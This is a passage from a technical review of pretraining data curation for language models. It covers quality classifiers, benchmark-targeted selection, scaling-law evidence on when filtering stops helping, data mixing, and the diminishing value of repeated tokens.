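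More recent open models mostly adapt these designs. *Olmo 3* uses DCLM's approach, but adds two collections of conversations with chatbots to the good examples. It also sorts pages into 24 topics and ranks each page only against others on the same topic. *EngGPT2* uses FineWeb-Edu itself, along with FineMath, whose classifier was trained on a million pages graded for clear reasoning and step-by-step solutions. Reflection, an AI company, released its first open model in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes separate procedures for web pages, code and scientific documents, designed to preserve technical text.

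### What the filter selects

The usual explanation of these filters is that they find web pages similar to the good examples. The result from Nait Saada and colleagues described earlier casts doubt on this, because their filter also favored pages for being unlike the ordinary web. A formula shows how strong that preference can be. For a page x, a perfect classifier's score is

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

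where p_ref is how likely the page is in the reference collection and p_web is how likely it is on the ordinary web. Suppose one kind of page makes up 10 percent of the reference collection and 10 percent of the web. Its score is 0.5. Another kind makes up 1 percent of the reference collection and 0.01 percent of the web, which gives it a score of 0.99. The filter prefers the second kind, although the first is ten times as common in the collection it is supposed to imitate.

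To check that this preference helps, the team compared the classifier with importance sampling, which selects documents to match the mix of text in the reference collection, without favoring text unlike the web. With OpenOrca as the reference, models trained on data selected by importance sampling predicted OpenOrca better than those trained on the classifier's selections, but did worse on the science questions.

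In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues selected the 20 percent of web pages most similar to OpenOrca and used them as a new, very large reference collection. A model trained directly on this collection reached 50.1 percent accuracy. They then trained a classifier to recognize the collection and kept the top 1 percent of web pages by its scores. A model trained on those pages reached 53.8 percent. They conclude that filtering can beat training on the reference text itself, even when there is plenty of it, because the filter's main benefit is removing bad text. Filtering did beat training on the reference here, but the reference was itself a loosely filtered web corpus. The result may show little more than that keeping 1 percent of pages works better than keeping 20 percent for a small model, which their other experiments had already found.

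*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, also from Apple, seems to point the other way. Mizrahi and colleagues make similarity the whole basis of selection, and measure it against the benchmarks themselves. Their method, called BETR, has three steps:

1. Turn a sample of 10 million web pages and thousands of benchmark questions into lists of numbers, so that similar texts have similar lists. The questions come from the benchmarks' training sets and not from the tests.
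2. Have each question rank all the sampled pages by similarity, and give each page the best rank that it gets from any question.
3. Train fastText to recognize the top 10 percent of the sample, then use it to score the whole corpus.

A page therefore needs to be very similar to just one of the questions. When the team instead scored pages by their average similarity to all the questions, the average benchmark score fell from 62.2 to 58.2.

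With ten well-known benchmarks as the target, BETR needed 1.8 times less compute than DCLM's filter to reach the same scores on one pool of web text, and 2.5 times less on another. Selecting text similar to the benchmarks therefore worked very well in this study, although the filter in the other study worked without doing so.

The main reason is that the two studies compare web pages with different things. OpenOrca is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, and much of it has little to do with school science. When Nait Saada and colleagues used questions from ARC-Easy as their reference, the conflict disappeared. Stricter filtering made models better at both predicting and answering those questions, and importance sampling worked well too. Similarity to the reference helps only to the extent that the reference resembles the test, and when the reference is a looser stand-in, a classifier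 happens to favor the part that resembles the test.

The method of comparison also matters. Mizrahi and colleagues also trained a fastText classifier to tell benchmark questions from web pages. The classifier was right 99.5 percent of the time, but models trained on its selections averaged 59.7, compared with 62.3 for models trained on BETR's. Presumably a question is so easy to recognize by its form that the classifier learns little about its content.

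The two studies also disagree about how strict a filter should be. Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best share to keep grows with training compute C, in FLOPs, approximately as

share kept (in percent) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

This formula gives 4 percent at 10²⁰ FLOPs and about 22 percent at 10²³. Larger models seem able to learn from text that would waste a small model's limited capacity. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend once they allowed for noise, and they suspect that Mizrahi and colleagues' result depends on extrapolation. It partly does, because most of the runs behind the formula used less than 10²² FLOPs. But the largest models that Nait Saada and colleagues trained used only about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and in Mizrahi and colleagues' data the strictest filter is best at nearly every compute level below 10²¹ FLOPs. Neither team should have expected to see much change within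 the range that both covered. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) takes the same trend to its limit and considers whether large models need a filter at all.

### Is quality just similarity to the test?

Developers tune their filters to raise benchmark scores, so "quality" may come to mean little more than similarity to the benchmarks. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), for example, defines quality as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for training, which is itself only a proxy for benchmark scores.

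The pattern of gains supports the worry. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu beat FineWeb by 11 points on ARC-Easy, but was slightly worse on HellaSwag and no better on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. BETR needed 10.4 times less compute than unfiltered text to reach the same score on ARC-Easy, but only 1.8 times less on WinoGrande. Filters help most with questions whose answers appear in particular documents, such as science facts, and least with skills that models can learn from almost any text.

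Leaked test questions don't seem to explain these gains. When DCLM's organizers removed the MMLU questions they could find in DCLM-Baseline, the MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7. Removing overlaps with the tests lowered BETR's score by only 0.2 points. Neither search would have caught reworded questions.

Defenders of benchmark-guided filtering reply that the tests measure real skills, so text that improves scores is good text. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Mizrahi and colleagues used BETR to target 39 other benchmarks, trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens from the same pool, and tested them on the original ten benchmarks.

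| Selection method | Ten well-known tests | 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

A model trained on unfiltered text scored 63.3 on the ten tests, which cover science, general knowledge and common sense. Many papers on filtering use a similar or shorter list. The model whose data was selected for the 39 other tests did as well on the ten as the model trained with DCLM's filter. In smaller runs, targeting more benchmarks also raised scores on tests outside the target set, once there were more than about five targets. So a filter can select something more general than the format of one test. But compared with DCLM's filter, selecting data for the ten tests raised scores on them by 1.7 points and lowered scores on the others by 2.1 points.

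Effective filters also don't all keep the same documents. DCLM's filter and the version of BETR aimed at the 39 tests gave nearly identical scores but agreed on only about a third of the documents to keep. Aiming BETR at Wikipedia, which most people would call good writing, gave scores no better than using no filter.

The reply is therefore partly right. Filters do improve skills beyond the tests that guided them, but part of any measured gain is specific to those tests. Both groups of benchmarks consist largely of short questions with known answers, so the experiment can't show how filtering affects a model's long-form writing or ordinary conversation. After fine-tuning on instructions, DCLM's 7-billion-parameter model scored 16.6 on AlpacaEval, which compares open-ended answers with those of a reference model. Google's Gemma scored 10.4 and Llama 3 scored 22.9. The filter evidently didn't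 ruin the model for conversation, but there was no unfiltered version to compare it with.

### What filters remove

Filtering for one kind of text removes others. Penedo and colleagues found that education, history and politics took up much more of FineWeb-Edu, which is filtered from FineWeb, than of FineWeb itself. Business, finance, law, entertainment, travel and real estate took up less. The reduction in legal text might be a drawback for a developer who wants a model for contract work.

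Some filters build such preferences in directly. The language model that graded pages for *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish model, was instructed to score gambling and adult pages 0 and advertising and property listings below 3.

Filters can also respond to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, changing only the presentation. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 or 7 percent of the pages rose above the cutoff. The effect appeared in all 26 subject areas they examined. Some of the higher scores may be fair, since a well-organized page can be easier to learn from. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked people to grade 100 pages whose scores had changed a lot, using the instructions written for the language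 model that trained the classifier. The people's grades were 0.77 points lower on average, so some of the classifier's tendency to give high scores probably came from that model.

Quality filters can also favor documents by length. FineWeb-Edu's documents are longer on average than FineWeb's, and Wang and colleagues suspect that language models give longer texts higher grades. Nait Saada and colleagues found that their OpenOrca classifier favored short pages because OpenOrca's texts are short.

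The evidence on dialects is thinner. Penedo and colleagues measured how well models trained on each corpus predicted various kinds of text. The FineWeb-Edu models were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting Reddit, 4chan and a collection of tweets in African American English. These results don't show whether the cause is dialect or informal writing in general, or how many pages in the dialect FineWeb-Edu's filter removed.

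The largest exclusion happens before quality filtering, when FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline and Olmo 3's web corpus drop pages that aren't in English. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) notes that the best-known filters were made and tested only for English. Newer filters cover more languages. FineWeb2-HQ has a classifier for each of 20 languages, and MuRating uses machine translation to extend English classifiers' judgments to 17.

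Strict filtering is also less practical in a language with less text, because the pages that remain must be repeated more often in training. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes training 1-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens of filtered text. In most of the languages tested, each token appeared at most twice. In Arabic, keeping the top 20 percent of pages meant repeating them 5 times, and keeping the top 10 percent meant 10 times.

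## Whether filtering still helps at very large scale

Strict filters leave too little Arabic text to train a model, and too little English text for a large enough training run. The developer then has to repeat pages that passed or accept pages that failed. This shortage leads to the strongest objection to curation, that a large enough model, trained for long enough, may do best on unfiltered text. If so, the gains from filtering described in the last section apply mainly to small models and would shrink or vanish in the largest runs.

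### Matching the filter to the compute budget

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) found that aggressive filtering of Common Crawl could make a GPT-like model worse at a wide range of tasks. Gao suspected that filtering too aggressively did harm because the filter's score was a poor proxy for quality.

The idea that how strictly to filter should depend on compute comes from Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*. They worked with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs. A popular filter keeps the 10 percent of pairs whose captions best fit their images. After training on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, models using the filtered data were 7.5 points more accurate, averaged over 18 tasks, than models using the whole pool. Beyond 450 million, models using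 the whole pool did better. By then, a model using the filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, compared with three or four times for a model using the whole pool.

To predict where such reversals happen, the team started from a power law in which the error falls as n^b, where n is the number of pairs seen and b is a negative number. The further b is below zero, the more useful the data. They then assumed that repetition wears b down:

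b after k repeats = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here τ is the number of repeats that halves b. The fitted b was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. By its fourth repetition, the best tenth was worth less than new pairs from the third-best tenth. According to the law, the best share of the pool to keep for accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, was 10 percent for runs of up to 100 million pairs, 20 percent for runs of up to 350 million and 30 percent for longer runs.

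These figures don't carry over to language models. CLIP compares each pair with many others, and Goyal and colleagues note that the reversal might come much later in a larger pool. Their explanation also depends on the pool staying the same size while compute grows. But *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports the same trend in language models trained without repeating any page, so running out of good text can't be the only reason looser filters work better in larger runs.

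### Training on everything

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, by Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto at Stanford, takes the trend to its limit. The team wanted to know the best loss that a corpus can give if compute is no constraint. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DataComp-LM's pool of 240 trillion, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them, often for many epochs (full passes over the text). Most of their comparisons use the smallest sample and five filters:

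| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens | Tokens left from 670 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two very common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Pages without much repeated text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
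| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

The main measure was the average loss on three other corpora: C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a language model. All three are much cleaner than the raw web, so the test did not obviously favor unfiltered training text.

With the 15-million-parameter model, the unfiltered pool had not caught up with the four looser filters after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 epochs, and showed no sign of doing so. With models of 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool beat all five filters given enough training, and it did so sooner with larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool. The unfiltered pool was the worst choice at small compute budgets but the best at large ones.

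DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because it had only 14 million tokens, which is very little even for a small model. The test was therefore repeated with 100 million tokens of it, more than RefinedWeb had, and the pool still did better. The result for the English filter is more surprising, because the pool consists mostly of text that this filter would remove, much of it in other languages, yet it eventually made models better at predicting English.

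There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, even the loosest of these filters removes half the text. Losing that much hurt a well-trained model more than keeping the junk did, but a filter that removed only the worst 5 percent might still have helped. Second, the experiment judged models by their loss, and Nait Saada and colleagues had found that filtering with a classifier can improve a model's answers to science questions while making it worse at predicting text. Mohri and colleagues did check three benchmarks, including ARC-Easy, and saw roughly the same pattern, but the scores were much noisier.

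### Adding junk on purpose

The team then made the pool worse. In one test, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and added documents made of these words in random order. In another, they added real web pages from outside the sample, with each page's words shuffled. They added up to eight times as much shuffled text as original text.

Both kinds of junk hurt the 15-million-parameter model at every dose. As models grew, random strings did less damage, and a 20 percent dose helped slightly. The team suggests that the strings may have discouraged memorization, or that they resemble real text because they contain short words separated by spaces.

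Shuffled pages were useful. For a model with 330 million parameters, every shuffled mixture except the most extreme one beat the clean pool after about 11 billion training tokens. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together. If the words in "The capital of France is Paris" are shuffled, a model can still learn that "France" and "Paris" are connected.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Subramanyam and colleagues, in which a corpus with half its documents spoiled trained a model about as well as the clean half alone. But that experiment held the total number of tokens fixed, so each spoiled document replaced a clean one. Mohri and colleagues kept all the clean text, added junk to it and trained for as long as needed. Together, the experiments suggest that junk wastes compute but does little lasting damage to a large model, so filtering still helps developers with limited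 compute.

### Why a larger model can absorb junk

The team explains this with one of the simplest possible neural networks, which multiplies its input by a matrix. The rank of the matrix limits how many independent patterns the network can store. Suppose the training data contains five kinds of text, three useful and two junk, and each has one pattern to learn. A network with room for only four patterns will minimize its average error by dropping the one that contributes least. If one of the useful kinds is rare and the junk is common, the network will drop the useful pattern. A network with room for all five can keep them all, so the junk doesn't add to its error. The team proves that the extra error equals the sum of the squared strengths of the patterns that don't fit, and that ordinary training methods will find the best solution.

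The proof assumes that inputs of different kinds never overlap, so the network can always tell junk from useful text. Real models have to tell them apart using the text they have read so far. At the first word of a document they have no earlier text to use, and the advantage of adding shuffled pages disappeared there, as the argument would predict. The argument also assumes unlimited data, and it explains only why junk might be harmless. The benefit of shuffled pages needs the separate explanation about words that occur together.

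### Text that is false

The team makes an exception for text that looks good but is wrong. A model trained often enough on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong capital, and extra capacity doesn't help, because nothing marks the claim as junk.

A second theory of when filtering helps in such cases treats the model as answering a question by a weighted vote among similar training examples. Filtering then helps only if it removes a larger share of the wrong examples than of the right ones. Suppose a filter keeps 20 percent of the right examples and 10 percent of the wrong ones. If half the votes were right before filtering, two-thirds are right afterward. If 90 percent were right before, only about 95 percent are right afterward.

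Mohri and colleagues argue that the web is closer to the second case. They searched Common Crawl for pages with keywords from MMLU questions, then had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy they found an average of 2.03 supporting pages per question and 0.14 contradicting ones. In medical genetics the figures were 2.80 and 0.23, and in world religions they found no contradictions. The team calls this a very brief study, and it covers academic subjects with rare keywords, where few errors are likely. The results could be quite different for pages about diets, investments or recent politics.

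If the exception holds, filtering for accuracy should stay useful longer than other kinds of filtering as models grow. Classifiers that use little compute, such as fastText, are poorly suited to filtering for accuracy.

### The projection to 10³⁰ FLOPs

A sample of 670 million tokens says little by itself about a pool of 240 trillion, so the team measured how the crossing point moves as the pool grows. They did this only for RefinedWeb. The crossing point is the number of training tokens at which a model on the unfiltered pool first beats the best loss that a model of the same size can reach on the filtered text, however long it trains. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the results were approximately:

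| Pool size | Epochs to cross | Training tokens to cross |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion |

When the pool grew 15-fold, the point at which unfiltered text overtook filtered text moved out about 150-fold. A model with 80 million parameters did not reach that point on the largest pool. Larger models reached it in far fewer epochs, so the model has to grow along with the pool for unfiltered text to do better.

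To project further, the team had to assume how models and training runs grow together. They tried fixing the ratio of training tokens to parameters at 600, following DeepSeek V4, and separately tried fixing the number of epochs at four. For each model size, they estimated the pool size whose crossing point met the assumption and calculated the compute, then drew a straight line through the results on logarithmic scales. Both lines reach a pool of 240 trillion tokens at about 10³⁰ FLOPs.

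The two versions give the same compute but imply very different runs. If compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, the first would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for 42 epochs, and the second would train one with about 170 trillion parameters for four epochs.

Mohri and colleagues put the largest current pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. Parekh (2026) reports in a newsletter post, *AI*, that *The New York Times* has since estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷. The projected crossing, at 10³⁰ FLOPs, would therefore take about a thousand times the compute of today's largest runs. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the largest runs grew at that rate, they would reach 10³⁰ FLOPs in about six years.

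The measured pools span a factor of 15, but the extrapolation extends to the full pool, which is 24,000 times larger than the largest of them. Over that range the projected compute rises by roughly nine orders of magnitude, so a 10 percent error in the slope would change the result about eightfold, and a slight bend in the line could change it far more. Each line has only one point per model size, and some of the crossing points behind the lines are projections from runs that stopped early. With so few points, the close fit (R² above 0.99) is weak evidence.

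Duplicates are another problem. Small random samples rarely contain more than one copy of a page, so the "unfiltered" samples were in effect already deduplicated. In four epochs of training on the full pool, a page with 100 copies would appear 400 times. The team acknowledges this difference but doesn't expect it to change the general conclusion. They also tested only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and a pool collected before 2023, when the web had much less machine-written text.

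Another extrapolation gives a very different answer. In the formula from Mizrahi and colleagues, the best share of data to keep grows with the fourth root of compute and reaches 100 percent at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which the largest runs have already passed. Their pool had already been filtered with RefinedWeb's rules, so this would be the point where the quality classifier stops helping, not where all filtering does. The two estimates differ by more than four orders of magnitude, so the point where filtering stops helping is very uncertain, although the trend toward keeping more data as compute grows is much better established.

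### Slope or shift

In the Chinchilla formula, the penalty for limited data is B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens. A better corpus could lower B, which cuts the penalty by the same proportion at every scale, or raise β, which makes the penalty fall faster as D grows. If β is 0.20 and a new corpus lowers B by 20 percent, developers need about a third as many tokens to reach the same penalty, whether the run is small or large. If β changes too, the saving depends on scale, and the corpus that is better for small runs can be worse for large ones. For example, if one corpus has a penalty of 100/D^0.20 and another has 300/D^0.24, the first is better at 10 billion tokens (1.00 versus 1.19) and the second is better at 10 trillion (0.23 versus 0.25).

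*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 versions of the same Common Crawl text. Fourteen were produced by filtering and deduplication, and nine contained text rewritten by a language model. The team trained over 2,000 models of up to 8 billion parameters and fitted a separate scaling law to each version.

Both the coefficients and the exponents changed. Earlier studies had found that changes in model architecture mainly affect the coefficients, so data work would differ from model design in this respect. Stricter filtering didn't consistently improve the exponents, though. Corpora with a higher β usually had a higher B, with a rank correlation of 0.96 among the filtered versions. The curves that fall fastest therefore tend to start highest, and many of them cross.

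The exact figures are less reliable. The team estimated that removing exact duplicates cut the text by only 17 percent but made training 100 times as efficient. That estimate depends on curves extended far beyond the models used to fit them. The fitted loss floor, E, was 0.05 for the deduplicated corpus, compared with 1.69 in the Chinchilla fit. A floor of 0.05 would mean that a perfect model could predict text almost without error.

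Ardalani and colleagues found that, across 299 combinations of training and test text, 59 percent of their standard fits gave a loss floor below 0.1, mostly because there were too few large runs to estimate it well. They then tried a method that pulls the floor toward a theoretical estimate, scaled by a factor chosen to fit the observed losses. This reduced the share of near-zero floors to 3 percent, and the differences between corpora remained. There is therefore fairly good evidence that changing the data alters the slope, but weaker evidence for any particular slope. The study also didn't test a quality classifier like DCLM's, the kind of filter most relevant here.

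A compute multiplier measured on small models may overstate how much a strict filter helps frontier models. Ardalani and colleagues recommend testing data choices at or near the size of the intended run.

### Labs short of both compute and text

The objection assumes that compute is plentiful and text is scarce. Today's labs are short of both, and their shortage of text depends on how they divide compute between model size and training tokens. The table shows how many epochs a run of 10²⁷ FLOPs would need at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and at DeepSeek V4's ratio of 600.

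| | 20 tokens per parameter | 600 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens needed | 58 trillion | 316 trillion |
| Epochs over DCLM-Baseline (3.8 trillion tokens) | 15 | 83 |
| Epochs over the pool after RefinedWeb's rules (24 trillion) | 2.4 | 13 |
| Epochs over the whole pool (240 trillion) | 0.24 | 1.3 |

A filter as strict as DCLM-Baseline's is probably too strict for either run if the web is the only source. Repeated text loses half its value after about four to ten epochs, according to *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), and 15 epochs is well past that. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that up to ten epochs of strictly filtered text can beat a single pass over a looser selection ten times the size, at compute budgets spanning several orders of magnitude. But both runs in the table would need more than ten epochs.

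Dropping the filter would also be a mistake. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run can use only a quarter of the pool, so the lab has to leave out the rest anyway, and filtering is a better way to choose than random sampling. At 600 tokens per parameter, the run could use everything once, but each junk page would still take up compute that could have gone to training on a good page a second or third time. Mohri and colleagues themselves expect filtering to remain important when compute is the limiting factor.

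A lab at this scale should loosen its filters as its budget grows. It can keep mid-quality pages, which a small model would do better without, and still drop the worst ones. A good ranking is then more useful than a simple cutoff, because the lab also has to decide how much of each kind of text to use and how often to repeat it.

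## Mixing, repeating and ordering the data

After scoring and ranking the documents, a developer still has to decide what share of the training text should come from each source, how often to repeat the scarcer text, and which text to save for the end of training.

If a developer doesn't adjust the mix, each source's share of the training data matches its share of the available data. Developers call this the natural distribution. In the pool that the Allen Institute assembled for Olmo 3, web pages make up 87 percent of the tokens and code 1.5 percent. These shares reflect what people have put online, which may not be the best mix for training a model.

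### Setting the shares

GPT-3's developers gave Wikipedia extra weight because they thought it was good text. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to replace that kind of judgment with measurement. They trained 512 models of 1 million parameters, each on a different random mixture of 17 sources, and recorded each model's loss on web pages. They then fitted a regression that predicts this loss from each source's share of the mixture. The regression can score a million candidate mixtures in under 10 seconds, and the team averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted loss to get the mixture for a large model.

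To check the predictions, they trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters on different mixtures. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97, although all 512 tiny runs together took about 2 percent of the compute of one larger run. The mixture affected some skills much more than others. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best of the 64 models scored 33.5 and the worst 18.9, while on Social IQA the gap was 1.5 points. General web text was more strongly associated with good scores than Wikipedia was.

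Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe in *Olmix* the version of this method used for Olmo 3. They found models of 1 million parameters too unreliable for choosing mixtures and used models of 30 million instead. They also limited repetition, because earlier methods assumed an endless supply of every source and could produce mixtures that needed far more of a source than exists. Because sources change during a model's development, the team keeps the relative shares of the unchanged sources fixed and recalculates only the rest. This kept 95 percent of the gain with 74 percent fewer small runs.

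In their test with 1-billion-parameter models and 64 sources and topics, the best mixture reached the natural distribution's final score in a third of the training steps. This compute multiplier of about 3 is as large as those of many filters. But the natural distribution is a weak baseline, since few developers would use it unadjusted, and the team chose the mixture to do well on the same kinds of tests used to measure the gain.

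Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, wanted a formula that would also predict the loss of larger models. They added one term to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + C_k h_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss on a target text that the developer chooses, and h₁ to h_k are the shares of the k sources. Each source's C and γ describe how much it helps with the target and how that help changes as its share grows. The best shares in this formula don't depend on model size or run length, so a developer can find them with small models. In a second version, A and B vary with the shares, so the best mixture depends on scale, but the simpler version did about as well in practice.

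The team fitted the law to models of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion. The average error ranged from 0.3 percent on C4 to 4.5 percent on Wikipedia. They also used the law to find the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes, one of the collections used to train DCLM's filter. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on that mixture scored 37 percent on MMLU, compared with 30 percent for a model trained on equal shares. A model trained on the corpus's default shares scored 25 percent, no better than guessing. On ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the same models were within two points of each other. Some of the MMLU gap may therefore reflect which models had learned to handle that test's format rather than how much they knew.

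The small runs used to fit the law took four times as much compute as one 7-billion-parameter run, though Shukor and colleagues later found that 10 to 20 different mixtures are enough for a good fit. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a newer law. In all four settings tested, its mixtures gave lower perplexity than those from the earlier law or *RegMix*.

The table shows how Olmo 3's main mixture differs from its pool. The last column divides the tokens used by the tokens available.

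| Source | Available (billions of tokens) | Used (billions of tokens) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.6 |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.8 |
| Code | 137 | 409 | 3.0 |
| Web pages with mathematics | 34 | 152 | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21 | 51 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Wikipedia makes up 0.04 percent of the mixture, and training uses less than one full pass through it. Based on results from the small models, the team favored web pages about science, mathematics and software. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models, the new topic proportions made results worse on only 13 of 54 tasks.

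This emphasis on technical text seems to have weakened the model's general knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scores 54.7 on mathematics and 30.7 on code, compared with 41.7 and 10.4 for its predecessor, OLMo 2. But on trivia questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it scores 60.4, compared with 70.8. *Olmo 3* attributes a "slight degradation" in general knowledge to this emphasis. A ten-point drop is more than slight, though some of it may come from other differences between the two models.

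### How much a repeated token is worth

Olmo 3's mixture repeats its mathematical web pages more than four times. To measure what such repeats are worth, the team behind *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* trained over 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and for up to 1,500 epochs. They summarized the results with a formula for effective data, D', which is the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

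D' = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose value, and its fitted value is about 15. The first pass counts in full, and each later pass is worth about 6 percent less than the one before it.

Suppose a developer has 100 billion unique tokens. Four epochs mean three repeats, so the effective data is

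100 + 100 × 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 372 billion tokens

The model trains on 400 billion tokens, and they are worth 93 percent as much as fresh ones. Forty epochs mean 39 repeats:

100 + 100 × 15 × (1 − e^(−39/15)) ≈ 1,489 billion tokens

Over forty passes through the same text, the model trains on 4,000 billion tokens but gets only 37 percent of the value it would get from that many fresh tokens. The fortieth pass takes as much compute as the first but adds the equivalent of less than 8 billion fresh tokens. However many times the developer repeats the text, its total value can't exceed that of 1,600 billion fresh tokens.

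The figure for four epochs has good direct support. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. The figure for 40 epochs is probably too high. Under the formula, more repeats always help at least a little, but in some of the team's longer runs, including those with 44 epochs, the loss began to rise partway through training. The formula greatly underestimates the final loss of these runs, in which the model overfit, meaning that it memorized its training text and got worse at predicting other text.

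A developer who is short of English text can also add code. The same study found that mixing in Python could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests that involved only ordinary language.

### Repeating good text or adding mediocre text

The formula does not account for differences in quality, but a developer usually has to choose between another pass over excellent pages and a first pass over mediocre ones. Fang and colleagues found that up to ten passes over DCLM-Baseline can beat one pass over the less strictly filtered RefinedWeb selection. This result depends on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step and so makes memorization harder.

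The largest experiment used models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens in total. With ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline and the usual weight decay, the average score over 22 tests was 0.489. Doubling the weight decay raised it to 0.523. A single pass over ten times as much DCLM-Baseline text scored 0.550, so repetition lowered the score even with the better setting.

Repetition hurt better corpora no less than worse ones. But the better corpora started from a higher score, so the more strictly filtered data stayed ahead until repetition had erased its advantage. That happened sooner when the model was large relative to the number of training tokens. Fang and colleagues expect that if text were much scarcer than compute, a few passes over RefinedWeb would beat many passes over DCLM-Baseline.

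Repeating the best documents more often than the rest can help when text is limited. Researchers tested this by ranking documents by the worse of two measures, the quality classifier's score and the number of copies in the original corpus. They then selected 138 billion tokens to train 7-billion-parameter models. When they could choose from all 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, taking one copy of each of the best documents worked best. The resulting model scored 46.0 percent on MMLU, compared with 42.2 percent for one trained on a random sample. When they had only about twice as much text as they needed, it was better to include several copies of the best documents and fewer of those ranked lower.

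Olmo 3 uses a similar rule for web pages. Within each topic, it drops the lowest-rated pages and repeats higher-rated pages more often, up to seven times. In one example, the bottom 40 percent of pages are left out and the top 5 percent appear seven times. Web pages therefore average only 0.6 passes in the table above, although some are repeated many times.

### Getting more from the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with a fixed corpus and unlimited compute. Using 200 million tokens from DCLM, they first tuned the number of epochs and the model size in a standard recipe. The lowest loss was 3.75, and training for more epochs or using a larger model raised the loss.

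They then raised weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual value, which allowed larger models to keep improving. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Models that start from different random parameters and train on the text in a different order seem to learn somewhat different things from it.

The team estimates that the standard recipe would need 2.09 times as much text to match the loss of one 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with high weight decay, and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five. The paper's best-known figure, 5.17 times, is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. Gains were similar with corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens, but large modern models train on thousands of times more text.

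A lab wouldn't have to run the ensemble for its users. The researchers trained a single 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight models of that size, and that model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. They also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, each trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while one model trained in the usual way on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent.

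This improves the training method and leaves the text unchanged. For a lab with little good text, it has the same effect as finding several times more. It isn't a compute multiplier, though, because it uses much more compute to get by with less text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explores another substitute for data, a different type of language model that gets more out of repeated text.

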